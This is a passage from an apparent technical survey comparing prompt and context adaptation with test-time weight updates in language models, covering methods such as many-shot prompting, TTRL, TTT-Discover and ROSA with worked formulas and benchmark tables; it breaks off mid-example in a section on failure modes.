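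Yu and colleagues also prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed model can produce every possible set of answers, even if the prompt's length can grow as a power of the answers' length. As the prompt gets longer, the question makes up less of the model's input, and the model's outputs for two different questions become more alike. Others have proved that prompts are Turing complete, meaning that the right prompt can make a model compute anything computable. The results are compatible because those proofs use a transformer built for the purpose, while users have to work with an existing model.

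### A true ceiling or a weak search

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied a case small enough to distinguish a limit on what any prompt can do from a failure to find the best prompt. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of one coin, whose bias was drawn uniformly at random. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), and training brings a network close to this rule. A prompt is a series of flips that the network reads before the real ones.

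Suppose the new task is to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Given a prompt of six flips with one head, the model predicts a 2/8, or 25%, chance of heads. Given 500 flips with 100 heads, it predicts 101/502, or about 20.1%, and further flips hardly change the prediction. So a good prompt exists for this task if the prompt can be long enough.

Now suppose half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The best predictor starts at 50% and moves close to 20% or 80% within a few flips. No prompt made of flips gets the network to predict this way. After a balanced prompt, its predictions stay near 50% for longer, and after a prompt full of tails, they are slow to rise towards 80% when the coin favours heads. In Bayesian terms, the task needs a distribution over the coin's bias with two peaks, but the network's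 has only one after any prompt.

The experiment agreed with the theory. On the two-coin task, an exhaustive search of the 64 possible six-flip prompts found none that brought the network to the best achievable predictions. Continuous prompts came closer but also fell short, even with 25 vectors instead of six. Training all the weights succeeded, and so did a LoRA adapter on the Transformer.

The result is hard to apply to a large language model, because such a model has been trained on text about probability and a user can tell it in one sentence that the coin is one of two. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks are really new to a model trained on so much text. They cite Petrov and colleagues, who found earlier that tuned prompts can "elicit skills present in the pretrained model" but can't add new ones.

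Nobody can try every prompt on a real language model, so failed prompts can't prove a supposed ceiling, although one good prompt can disprove it. In GEPA's experiments with Qwen3 8B, the search that always edited the best prompt soon stalled, which could have been mistaken for a ceiling, but the search that used the Pareto frontier rule gained twice as much with the same model.

A better test would run several different prompt searches with growing budgets and record each one's best score on new tasks. It would also include a context in which an expert explains the whole procedure, and an adapter trained on the same examples as the searches. If the expert's context scores far above the searches, the searches were weak. If all the searches level off at about the same score, the expert's context does no better, and the adapter scores well above them, a true ceiling is more likely. If the adapter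 fails too, the experiment can't show whether the problem is the training, the model or the grader.

Claims that prompting has a ceiling usually rest on limited evidence. *Words & Weights* (2026) reports that changing the prompt and weights together raised Qwen3-8B's score on a set of mathematics problems to about 81%, above every prompt-only method in the comparison. The paper describes this as moving "beyond the prompt-only ceiling", but a better prompt than those the paper tested might still close the gap.

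### Thousands of examples

Even where a context can elicit the skill, adding more to it eventually stops helping. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this on Banking77, where a model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 classes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 70 examples per class, or 5,390 in total. Accuracy rose steadily at first, then levelled off at about 50 to 70 examples per class, increasing only from 80.8% to 82.3% over that range.

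The plateau is somewhat uncertain because accuracy levels off only at the end of the range, where 5,390 examples fill the model's entire window of 128,000 tokens. The effect of adding more examples therefore can't be tested on this model. Accuracy also varied by 2 to 3 points across ten random orders of the examples, which is more than it gained from the last 1,540 examples.

Picking one example per class for its similarity to the customer's question gave 83.4% accuracy, so 77 chosen examples did slightly better than 5,390 random ones. Using the same rule to pick 70 per class lowered accuracy to 67.4%. Upasani and colleagues suggest that the extra examples were redundant and that balancing the classes made the prompt less varied. Accuracy held up better as the prompt grew when examples were drawn at random without regard to class.

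They also tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on other kinds of tasks. Scores are percentages, except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Task | No examples | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information (FDA) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
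| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| Translation, English to German | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

Four examples raised the model's score on ARC-Challenge from 39% to 94%. Most of that gain probably comes from showing the model what form the answer should take, since four examples can't teach it that much science. In translation, where the output is open-ended and the model already knows the task, examples added only about 3 points. On GPQA, the small gain from four examples almost disappeared with 32 examples. Upasani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the detailed scaling results come from a single benchmark.

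### How attention thins out

A model can also fail to use information in a long context that it would have used in a short one. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) traces part of this problem to the arithmetic of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer draws on earlier text.

At each position, the model computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every earlier token. The better the match, the higher that token's score z. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

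share of token j = e^(z_j) / (sum of e^(z_i) over all tokens i)

The model then averages information from the tokens, weighted by these shares. Suppose the answer depends on one token, the needle, which scores 5 points higher than each of m other tokens. The needle's share is e⁵/(e⁵ + m), or about 148/(148 + m).

| Other tokens | Needle's share with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for a share of one half |
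|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 |

The needle hasn't changed, but its share of the attention has shrunk to almost nothing, which Bansal and colleagues call score dilution. To keep a fixed share, the needle's score lead over other tokens has to grow with the logarithm of the context's length, and frozen weights don't guarantee that it will. The example is a bad case because it assumes every other token scores about equally high, while in most documents many tokens are irrelevant and score much lower.

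Qwen3-4B shows the same pattern. The model had to find one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions and could write out its reasoning first. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, the share of attention on the relevant tokens fell from 0.46 to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. When the task was to find a bug in a code repository, accuracy fell from 50% to 10% between 512 and 10,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helps little in such cases because the model generates each new token with the same attention weights. If the relevant tokens never get a reasonable share of attention during the reasoning, the reasoning can't pass their information on to the answer.

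### A few gradient steps on the given context

Bansal and colleagues propose a remedy that changes how the model searches the context but leaves the text unchanged. The model reads the whole context once and stores the key and value vectors (the values hold the information that attention averages). The method then picks a random stretch of 128 tokens from the context, measures how well the model predicts each next token, and takes a gradient step that changes only the matrices producing the queries. After 32 such steps, the model answers the question.

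Updating only the queries keeps the compute manageable. A step that changed all the weights would make the stored keys and values out of date, so the model would have to read everything again. On a context of 100,000 tokens, one such step takes as much compute as generating about 120,000 tokens, while all 32 query-only steps together take about as much as generating 8,192. On one A100 graphics processor, the 32 steps added about 14 seconds per input for Qwen3-4B. Reading the input took 15 seconds for 8,000 tokens and 234 seconds for 128,000.

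Bansal and colleagues prove that, with a loss that rewards attention to the needle, a small gradient step moves the query towards the needle's key and away from the average of the other keys. The proof doesn't directly cover the actual method, which isn't given the needle's location and trains on random stretches of text. The measurements are better evidence. On the longest transaction logs, the model put 0.25 of its attention on the relevant tokens and reached 8.4% accuracy after the gradient steps, compared with 0.04 and 1% for reasoning alone. On logs of 512 tokens, where dilution is mild, accuracy was lower with the steps (28%) than with reasoning (36%).

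On six kinds of task from LongBench-v2, a test of long-document understanding, the steps raised Qwen3-4B's average from 27.0 to 39.6. On eight datasets from ZeroScrolls, a similar test, the average rose from 18.4 to 32.5. The lower scores on both tests are for the frozen model answering immediately. It did better when it used the same compute as the steps for written reasoning, scoring 33.5 and 23.9, which reduces the steps' advantage to 6.1 and 8.6 points. The steps helped most when the model had to find an answer within a long text, and less reliably with summaries. On QMSum, which asks for summaries of meetings, the score fell from 10.9 to 8.6. The learning rate was chosen for each dataset using labelled validation questions, which a deployed system may not have, although performance on the synthetic tasks changed little over a tenfold range of rates.

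### Old and new experience in one window

An agent can keep everything it writes to its memory store, but only a small part fits into the context for any one task. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, tested what happens when old and new experience compete for that space. A frozen model, Qwen-Plus, did 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, storing its experience as it went. For each task, a keyword search copied the best match from the store into the context. One version of the agent stored whole attempts, and another stored short pieces of general advice.

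In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the first kind of task was to put an object somewhere and the second was to put a clean object somewhere. The instructions look almost the same, but the second kind also requires cleaning the object. When the agent's memory held only whole attempts at the second kind, the agent solved 80.5% of new tasks of that kind. When the memory also held attempts at the first kind, the agent solved 71.0%. It tended to copy the attempts at the first kind, which went straight from picking up the object to putting it down. The drop was concentrated in the tasks that the agent failed without memory, where success was 26.1 points lower.

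General advice carried over better. The agent solved 72.0% with advice from both kinds of task, compared with 65.5% with advice from the second kind alone. But 72.0% is hardly better than the 71.0% it solved with whole attempts, and both are well below 80.5%. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found an even larger advantage for raw attempts in one of its tests, with 76.6% accuracy when the agent kept them and 43.2% when a model kept rewriting them into lessons. Raw attempts seem to work best while the tasks stay the same, but they become a disadvantage when the tasks change in ways that the search can't detect. A prompt written for earlier tasks can become outdated in the same way. Raw attempts can also encourage an agent to skip checks.

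New experience can crowd out the old even when the program deletes nothing. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, Hu, Long and Wang stored each piece of advice separately. The agent solved 75.5% of the first kind of task after practising it. It then practised the second kind, searching for objects, which produced many nearly identical pieces of advice. Afterwards it solved only 65.5% of the first kind, less than the 70% it solved with no memory. The old advice was still stored, but the memory search kept returning the new entries. Combining all the advice from one task into a single entry avoided the loss. Each figure averages only two runs of 100 test tasks, so differences of a few points may be noise.

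### Do stronger models raise the ceiling?

These limits may be specific to particular models. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) gave "summarize the following table in one sentence" as an instruction that a human expert could follow but most language models of the time could not. Current models follow it easily. They can also use information that was not in their training data. *CL-bench* (2026) tests models on tasks whose contexts contain new or very obscure knowledge. The best-performing model, GPT-5.1, solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts, so nearly everything it solves depends on the context.

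Larger models also use long contexts better. The table gives average scores on the six LongBench-v2 task types for the Qwen3 models that Bansal and colleagues tested.

| Model size | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Gradient steps on the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 |
| 4 billion | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| 8 billion | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 |
| 32 billion | 39.6 | 54.2 | 60.5 |

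The largest model with frozen weights beats the 8-billion-parameter model with gradient steps, so using a larger model can help more than adapting a smaller one. But gradient steps add 6 to 9 points over written reasoning at every size, and the benefit shows no sign of disappearing as models grow. A larger model also doesn't always perform better with a very full context. On Banking77, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one with few examples, but with the largest number of examples its accuracy dropped and the smaller model caught up.

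More recent models still have trouble keeping what they learn through context. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures how much of an agent's improvement survives when the task switches to a new variant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most, though it was slower to adapt to new information. GPT-5.4 learning from its context kept almost nothing, as did the ACE method. Managing the context better doesn't reliably help. On CL-bench, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods gained little over giving the model the full text.

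*When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that agents may not need to overcome the limits of any one model. Suppose a model has a window of a million tokens, needs half of it for the current task, and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each of ten tasks a day. The notes fill the other half in 50 days. If a better model is released by then, it can take over the notes, compress them and continue. This approach works only if the model keeps what matters when it compresses the notes, which the models in *Useful Memories Become Faulty* did not do reliably. Until the next release, the agent is also limited to the abilities of its current weights.

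## How weights are updated while a model is in use

Test-time training changes a deployed model's weights with gradient steps, usually on a small LoRA adapter. The methods differ mainly in what they train on. Solved examples of the task are the most informative training data. When there are none, a method can train on the question itself, the answers the model gives most often, scores from a program, or a user's rejections.

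### Solved examples of the task

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani et al., 2024) focuses mainly on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The model is then given a new first grid and must produce the second one exactly.

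The obvious way to train on a puzzle is to treat each pair as a separate exercise. Akyürek and colleagues instead build small copies of the situation the model will face. Suppose a puzzle has solved pairs A, B and C and an unsolved grid D. The method hides one solved pair at a time, so that the model reads A and B and predicts the output of C, then reads A and C and predicts the output of B, and so on. These are called leave-one-out tasks. The method makes more of them by reordering the pairs, and by flipping, rotating or recolouring all the grids of a puzzle in the same way, up to 250 tasks per puzzle. For the task that hides C, the loss is

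L = −log π_θ(y_C | A, B, x_C) − log π_θ(y_B | A, x_B)

The second term also trains the model on the example outputs in the prompt. It leaves out the first example, because nobody can infer the rule before seeing one pair.

A few gradient steps on these tasks train a new adapter for the puzzle. The adapted model then reads A, B and C and predicts the output for D. It does this for several flipped and rotated versions of the puzzle, undoes the flips and rotations in its predictions, and chooses its two permitted guesses by vote. The adapter is no use for the next puzzle, so the model goes back to its original weights.

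An 8-billion-weight Llama model that had already trained on synthetic puzzles went from solving 18.3% of the 400 puzzles in the public validation set to solving 47.1%. The second figure includes the voting, so the gradient steps account for only part of the gain. The method reached 53.0% when applied to a stronger model from another group, and about 62% when combined with a system that writes programs. The average person scores 60.2%. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 82.8% when the paper's comparison was compiled.

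The design of the training tasks mattered a lot. On 80 puzzles, a 1-billion-weight model solved 38% fewer when trained on separate pairs than when trained on leave-one-out tasks. Leaving out the flips, rotations and recolouring reduced the number solved by 55%, and sharing one adapter among all the puzzles reduced it by 24%.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because it involves no voting. Llama 3.1 8B received ten solved examples of each task. The standard errors average 0.4 points.

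| Use of the ten examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| In the prompt, weights frozen | 50.5 |
| Training on separate pairs | 51.5 |
| Leave-one-out tasks, loss on the final output only | 54.4 |
| Leave-one-out tasks, examples in one fixed order | 55.7 |
| Leave-one-out tasks, loss on inputs as well as outputs | 55.9 |
| Leave-one-out tasks, full method | 57.8 |

The full method is a form of joint adaptation. The examples are in the prompt both during training and when the model answers, so the same ten examples change both c and θ. The combination beats the prompt alone by 7.3 points with no extra information. If the version trained on separate pairs stands in for training alone, the interaction term is 57.8 − 50.5 − 51.5 + 40.9 = −3.3 points, so the two gains overlap. The combination is still clearly better than either one alone. This estimate is rough because the two versions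 train on differently built tasks.

Accuracy rose by at least 2 percentage points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by at least 2 on two. The tasks that improved most included matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order, both of which follow a regular pattern. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating Boolean expressions, which takes several steps of calculation. According to MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* (2025), the method can also take five or ten minutes to produce an answer that normally takes less than one.

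### The text of the question

Users often provide no solved examples, but they always provide a question. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train on the questions alone. Their method, TLM, lowers the model's perplexity on a question x of T tokens:

P(x; θ) = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log π_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

This is the idea of dynamic evaluation applied to questions. The hope is that a model that predicts medical questions better will also answer them better. Let g_x be the gradient of the question's log-probability and g_y the gradient of the correct answer's. A small step of size η along g_x changes the log-probability of the correct answer by about

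η · (g_x · g_y)

The step therefore helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their dot product is positive. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found a positive product in 98.75% of 400 batches, each with 50 questions whose answers were known. The product may be negative more often for a single question, because averaging over 50 questions removes much of the noise.

TLM does not update the weights on questions that the model already predicts well, which are those with a perplexity below e³, or about 20. Above that threshold, it multiplies a question's loss by 0.1 times the question's perplexity divided by 20, so a question with a perplexity of 40 counts twice as much as one just over the threshold. The updates change only a LoRA adapter, which carries over from one question to the next.

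The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B on a whole set of questions before scoring its answers. In a second experiment, closer to real use, the model updated its adapter after every 100 questions it answered. Scores are in ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, from 0 to 100.

| Subject | Unadapted | Trained on all questions first | Updated along the way |
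|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 24.5 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
| Agriculture | 8.3 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Medicine | 12.7 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Finance | 23.3 | 32.4 | 24.6 |

Most of the gain in medicine and finance disappears when the model has to answer before it has trained on all the questions. ROUGE also favors this method, since a model that has learned a field's vocabulary will share more words with the reference answer whether or not its own answer is correct. Scores that count only exactly correct answers rose less consistently. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B improved from 76.1% to 80.7%, but Qwen2.5 7B only from 83.8% to 84.2%.

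Saka reached a similar conclusion about long documents. Models answered questions less accurately when most of a document was cut from the context. Gradient steps on the document lowered the prediction loss but recovered none of the lost accuracy. He concludes that the steps teach style and vocabulary, and that storing a document's content in the weights requires a different loss. The drop in loss also depended on the architecture. It was 5% to 8% in three models with standard attention, but less than 1% in two newer Qwen models that use linear attention in most layers. Those layers keep a small internal memory that changes as the model reads, so they already provide much of what the gradient steps would add.

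Other methods start afresh with each question. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, Xu, Chen and Yin (2026) train an adapter for a few steps on one prompt, generate the answer, and discard the adapter. They point out that this might fail because the probability of answer y given prompt x is P(x, y)/P(x), and training on the prompt raises the denominator. If the prompt becomes twice as probable, the prompt and the correct answer together must become more than twice as probable for the step to help. The method uses a small network to set a separate learning rate for each layer and step, based on the prompt. This network has to be trained beforehand on questions with known answers, although the adaptation itself doesn't use known answers.

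### Practice problems written by the model

Training on the question doesn't show the model how to solve anything. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*, have the model write its own solved examples. Given the question "Simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k)", for instance, the model wrote a similar one about (9 − 4x) + (6x − 11). The method, QueST, follows these steps for each question:

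1. The model writes five related problems with solutions.
2. A new adapter trains on them for 10 gradient steps, or 40 for problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The loss is −log π_θ(solution | problem).
3. The adapted model answers the original question.
4. The adapter goes back to zero.

No program checks the solutions, so the model may train on its own mistakes. Even so, average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 5.8 to 7.2 points for each of six models with 3 to 8 billion weights. TLM raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.7 points in the same comparison.

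An ablation on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, suggests that most of the gain came from writing related practice problems rather than from the LoRA adapter. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 53.4% unadapted, 66.6% with the practice problems but no LoRA, and 68.6% with both. "No LoRA" probably means that the problems served only as context. If so, writing them accounts for 13.2 of the 15.2 points gained, and training on them adds the other 2.

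The baselines are also surprisingly low. Song and colleagues measured 42.6% on MATH-500 for the unadapted Qwen3-8B, which QueST raised to 54.6%. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, measured 82.3% for the same unadapted model on the same benchmark, and both groups had turned off its long reasoning mode. On GPQA, where each question has four options, the unadapted Qwen3-4B-Base scored 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and QueST raised it to 47.0%. A model that does worse than guessing probably has trouble with the format of its answers, which five worked examples can fix without improving its reasoning.

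### Agreement among the model's own answers

In TTRL, Zuo and colleagues' method, the model attempts each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then updates the weights using 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for answers that match the label and 0 for the rest.

For example, a model might attempt a question eight times and answer 42, 42, 42, 42, 17, 17, 6 and 90. The label is then 42. The first four attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 for the first four and −0.5 for the others. If 42 is correct, this is the same update that an answer key would have produced.

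The vote can be right even when most attempts are wrong. If 30% of a model's attempts at a question give the correct answer and 20% give its most common wrong answer, then with 64 attempts the correct answer gets more votes than that wrong answer about 85% of the time. *TTRL* can therefore train on labels that are much more accurate than the model's individual answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels can be trusted.

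Zuo and colleagues argue that even a wrong label often produces correct rewards. Suppose the eight answers are 42, 42, 17, 6, 90, 31, 8 and 55, and all are wrong. The label is 42, so the six attempts with other answers get a reward of 0, as they would with the answer key, and six of the eight rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, 92% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rewards were correct, even though only 37% of its initial labels were.

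The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the vote can reward a wrong answer on a question that would otherwise have no effect on the weights. With the answer key, all eight rewards in the example would be 0, so every advantage would also be 0 and the weights would not change. With the vote, the mean reward is 0.25 and the two attempts that answered 42 have advantages of +0.75, so the update favours only that wrong answer. The improvement must therefore come mainly from questions on which the vote is right, and from skills learned on them that carry over to the rest.

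*TTRL* trains on all the questions of a benchmark together, going through them many times, and starts again from the original model for the next benchmark. This training led to a large improvement. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that were correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
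| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on labels from its own majority votes, its single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote over 64 attempts. The model can become more accurate than its first labels because it votes again as it improves, which makes later labels better. On MATH-500, its accuracy came close to what the same training achieved with the correct answers as labels.

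Some of this gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of the middle-level ones, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. The model had probably been rambling until it reached the limit, and agreement among its answers was enough to correct that.

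### A score on one hard problem

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on one open problem for hours, with a program that scores every attempt. The goal is a single solution, such as the fastest program or the tightest mathematical bound, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a model that does well on average. The average attempt can therefore be poor as long as one attempt sets a record, and the model is not needed afterwards.

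The method, TTT-Discover, trains a LoRA adapter on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It keeps a store of past solutions and repeats the following steps 50 times:

1. Pick eight solutions from the store as starting points.
2. For each one, put it in the prompt and sample 64 attempts to improve on it.
3. Score all 512 attempts and add the new solutions to the store.
4. Take one gradient step on the whole batch.

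The gradient step maximises an objective that favours the best attempts. For a starting solution s and reward R, it is

J(θ) = log( average of e^(β·R) over attempts from s )

When β is close to 0, raising J is like raising the average reward. When β is very large, only the best attempt matters. An attempt's advantage is e^(β·R) divided by the group's average of e^(β·R), minus 1. The calculation also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

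Suppose that four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and that β is 2.09.

| Reward | e^(β·R) | Advantage in TTT-Discover | Plain GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.95 | −1 |
| 1 | 8.1 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.1 | −0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 65.4 | +2.17 | +1 |

TTT-Discover makes middling attempts less probable because they did not produce the best result, whereas plain GRPO leaves their probability unchanged. In practice, TTT-Discover leaves each attempt out of the average it is compared with, which favours the best attempt even more.

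No fixed value of β worked well throughout. A large value makes training unstable early on, and a small one makes the advantages almost vanish later, when a new record might be only slightly better than the last. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), which builds on the method, gives the rule. The rule is to divide each e^(β·R) by the group's total, so that the resulting shares add up to 1, and choose the β at which their KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) from equal shares is ln 2. The shares are then as concentrated as if half the attempts had equal shares and the other half had none. The 2.09 in the example comes from this rule. If all the rewards were a hundred times smaller, β would be a hundred times larger and the advantages would be the same.

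The search also favours the best outcome over the average when it chooses starting points. Each stored solution's score is the best reward achieved by any attempt starting from it, plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for solutions that rank high in the store and smaller for those already used often, so the search also tries promising solutions that it has rarely used.

The comparison below includes 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training, the same number that TTT-Discover makes. The records are as of January 2026.

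| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |

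TTT-Discover set records on three of these four problems. On Erdős' problem, independent attempts also beat the earlier record, by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin. On the TriMul problem, where the task is to write a fast program for one operation in protein-structure prediction, the best program from independent attempts took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's. In a second programming contest, on an AMD chip, TTT-Discover did not significantly improve on the best human entry.

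*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) objects that the comparison with independent attempts doesn't match total compute. The number of attempts is the same, but the gradient steps take additional compute. A run costs about $500, which is reasonable for an open research problem but far too much for an ordinary question.

The gain also can't be credited to the weights alone, because TTT-Discover puts earlier solutions in the prompt and so changes c as well as θ. With the same model and number of attempts, OpenEvolve, a search program that adapts only the prompt, did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematics problems. That comparison is not quite fair either, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room.

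Like GRPO, the method learns nothing from a group of equal rewards, so it needs a score that can show small improvements. It also needs a capable starting model. With Qwen3-8B in place of gpt-oss-120b, the result on Erdős' problem was 0.380932, slightly worse than the human record.

### A user's rejection

In a conversation, the user's reaction to one answer may be the only score the model gets. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*, reduce this reaction to r = +1 if the user accepts the answer and r = −1 if not. Acceptance ends the task. After a rejection, their method, ROSA, updates a small subset of the weights once before the next attempt.

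The method first works out what the model's probabilities should become. The ideal new model earns as much reward as possible without moving far from the current one:

maximise (average of r) − β · KL(new model ‖ current model)

The larger β is, the less the model may change in response to one reaction. This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

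π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The user has judged only one answer, so ROSA applies the factor to that answer and leaves the others at 1. Suppose the model gave the rejected answer with probability 0.4 and β = 1. Multiplying 0.4 by e^(−1) gives 0.147. The other answers still total 0.6, so the new sum is 0.747, and dividing by it gives the rejected answer a target probability of 0.197. All the other answers become 34% more probable, including the bad ones, because the rejection doesn't indicate which of them the user would prefer.

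The next step is to find a change in the weights that produces this target. Let J be the gradient of the rejected answer's probability with respect to the weights. For a small change Δθ, the probability changes by about J · Δθ, and this should equal the gap between target and current value:

J · Δθ = 0.197 − 0.4 = −0.203

This is one equation with as many unknowns as there are trainable weights, so it has many solutions. The smallest is J times −0.203, divided by the squared length of J. With two weights and J = (0.3, 0.4), the squared length is 0.25 and the solution is Δθ = (−0.244, −0.325). Wei and colleagues write this as a least-squares problem and solve it with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids building a matrix with a row and column for every weight.

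An answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability, perhaps 10⁻²⁰, so removing some of that probability makes no noticeable difference to the other answers. The update still has an effect because the tiny probability appears in both the gap and the gradient and cancels out. For β = 1, the solution lowers the rejected answer's log-probability by about 0.63, however small the probability was. In effect, ROSA takes one ordinary gradient step away from the rejected answer and computes the step's length from β. How much this helps the next attempt depends on which similar answers the same weight change makes less probable.

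Wei and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, each rejection brings the model closer to the user's preferences. The proof assumes that the user rejects only unacceptable answers. It applies to the target probabilities, and a separate bound covers the errors from the approximate step. In experiments on reasoning tasks, a rejection usually means that the answer didn't match the known solution, so the simulated user is a reliable verifier. ROSA outperformed the baselines, but *Words & Weights*, a later paper from largely the same group, found that ROSA's gains levelled off early in a ten-turn conversation when nothing else changed.

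### Why specialising a model helps

A few gradient steps can improve a model that has already trained on a vast amount of text. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a compromise in ordinary training, which optimizes one set of weights to do well on average over very different texts. Those weights may not be the best ones for a particular prompt.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and two tasks, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. A user who only has the first task would be better off with w = 1, where its loss is 0. The loss on the second task then rises to 4, but this does no harm if the change lasts only as long as the first task. A large model, with billions of weights, can serve many tasks at once with less conflict, so on this account the benefit of updating the weights should shrink as models grow. Akyürek and colleagues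 found clear gains on ARC at 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, but that range is too narrow to settle whether the benefit shrinks with size.

The account fits ARC well, since a separate adapter for each puzzle beat a shared one. All ARC puzzles look alike to the model, and an update that helps with one rule can interfere with another. On BIG-Bench Hard, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. Its instructions clearly distinguish the tasks, and training on ordering five objects also helps with ordering three. Training with *TTRL* on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on others. In both cases the new weights were better for a whole family of tasks, so the original weights were not the best compromise even within that family.

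Specialisation can also explain why a model benefits from practice problems it wrote itself. The problems contain no knowledge from outside the model except what is in the question, but training on them shifts the weights towards the skills the question requires. A verifier adds information the model didn't have. For example, the weights of gpt-oss-120b didn't contain the running time of a newly written program on an H100, and each of the 25,600 timings added a little of that information.

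## How weight updates at test time go wrong

The methods in the previous section train on a substitute for the correct answer, such as a user's reaction, the model's most common answer or the text of the question. If the substitute is misleading, the update makes the model worse. An update can also do harm if the step is too large or its effects persist into tasks it was not meant for. Researchers have measured most of these failures on open models, but overfitting to noisy feedback in a conversation is so far mainly inferred.

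### A correct answer that the user rejects

Suppose a model answers a factual question correctly but brusquely, and the user replies that the tone is off. ROSA, the method of Wei and colleagues, reduces this reply to r = −1. If the model gave the answer with probability 0.6 and β = 1, the answer's target probability is

0.6 · e^(−1) / (0.6 · e^(−1) + 0.4) = 0.221 / 0.621 ≈ 0.36

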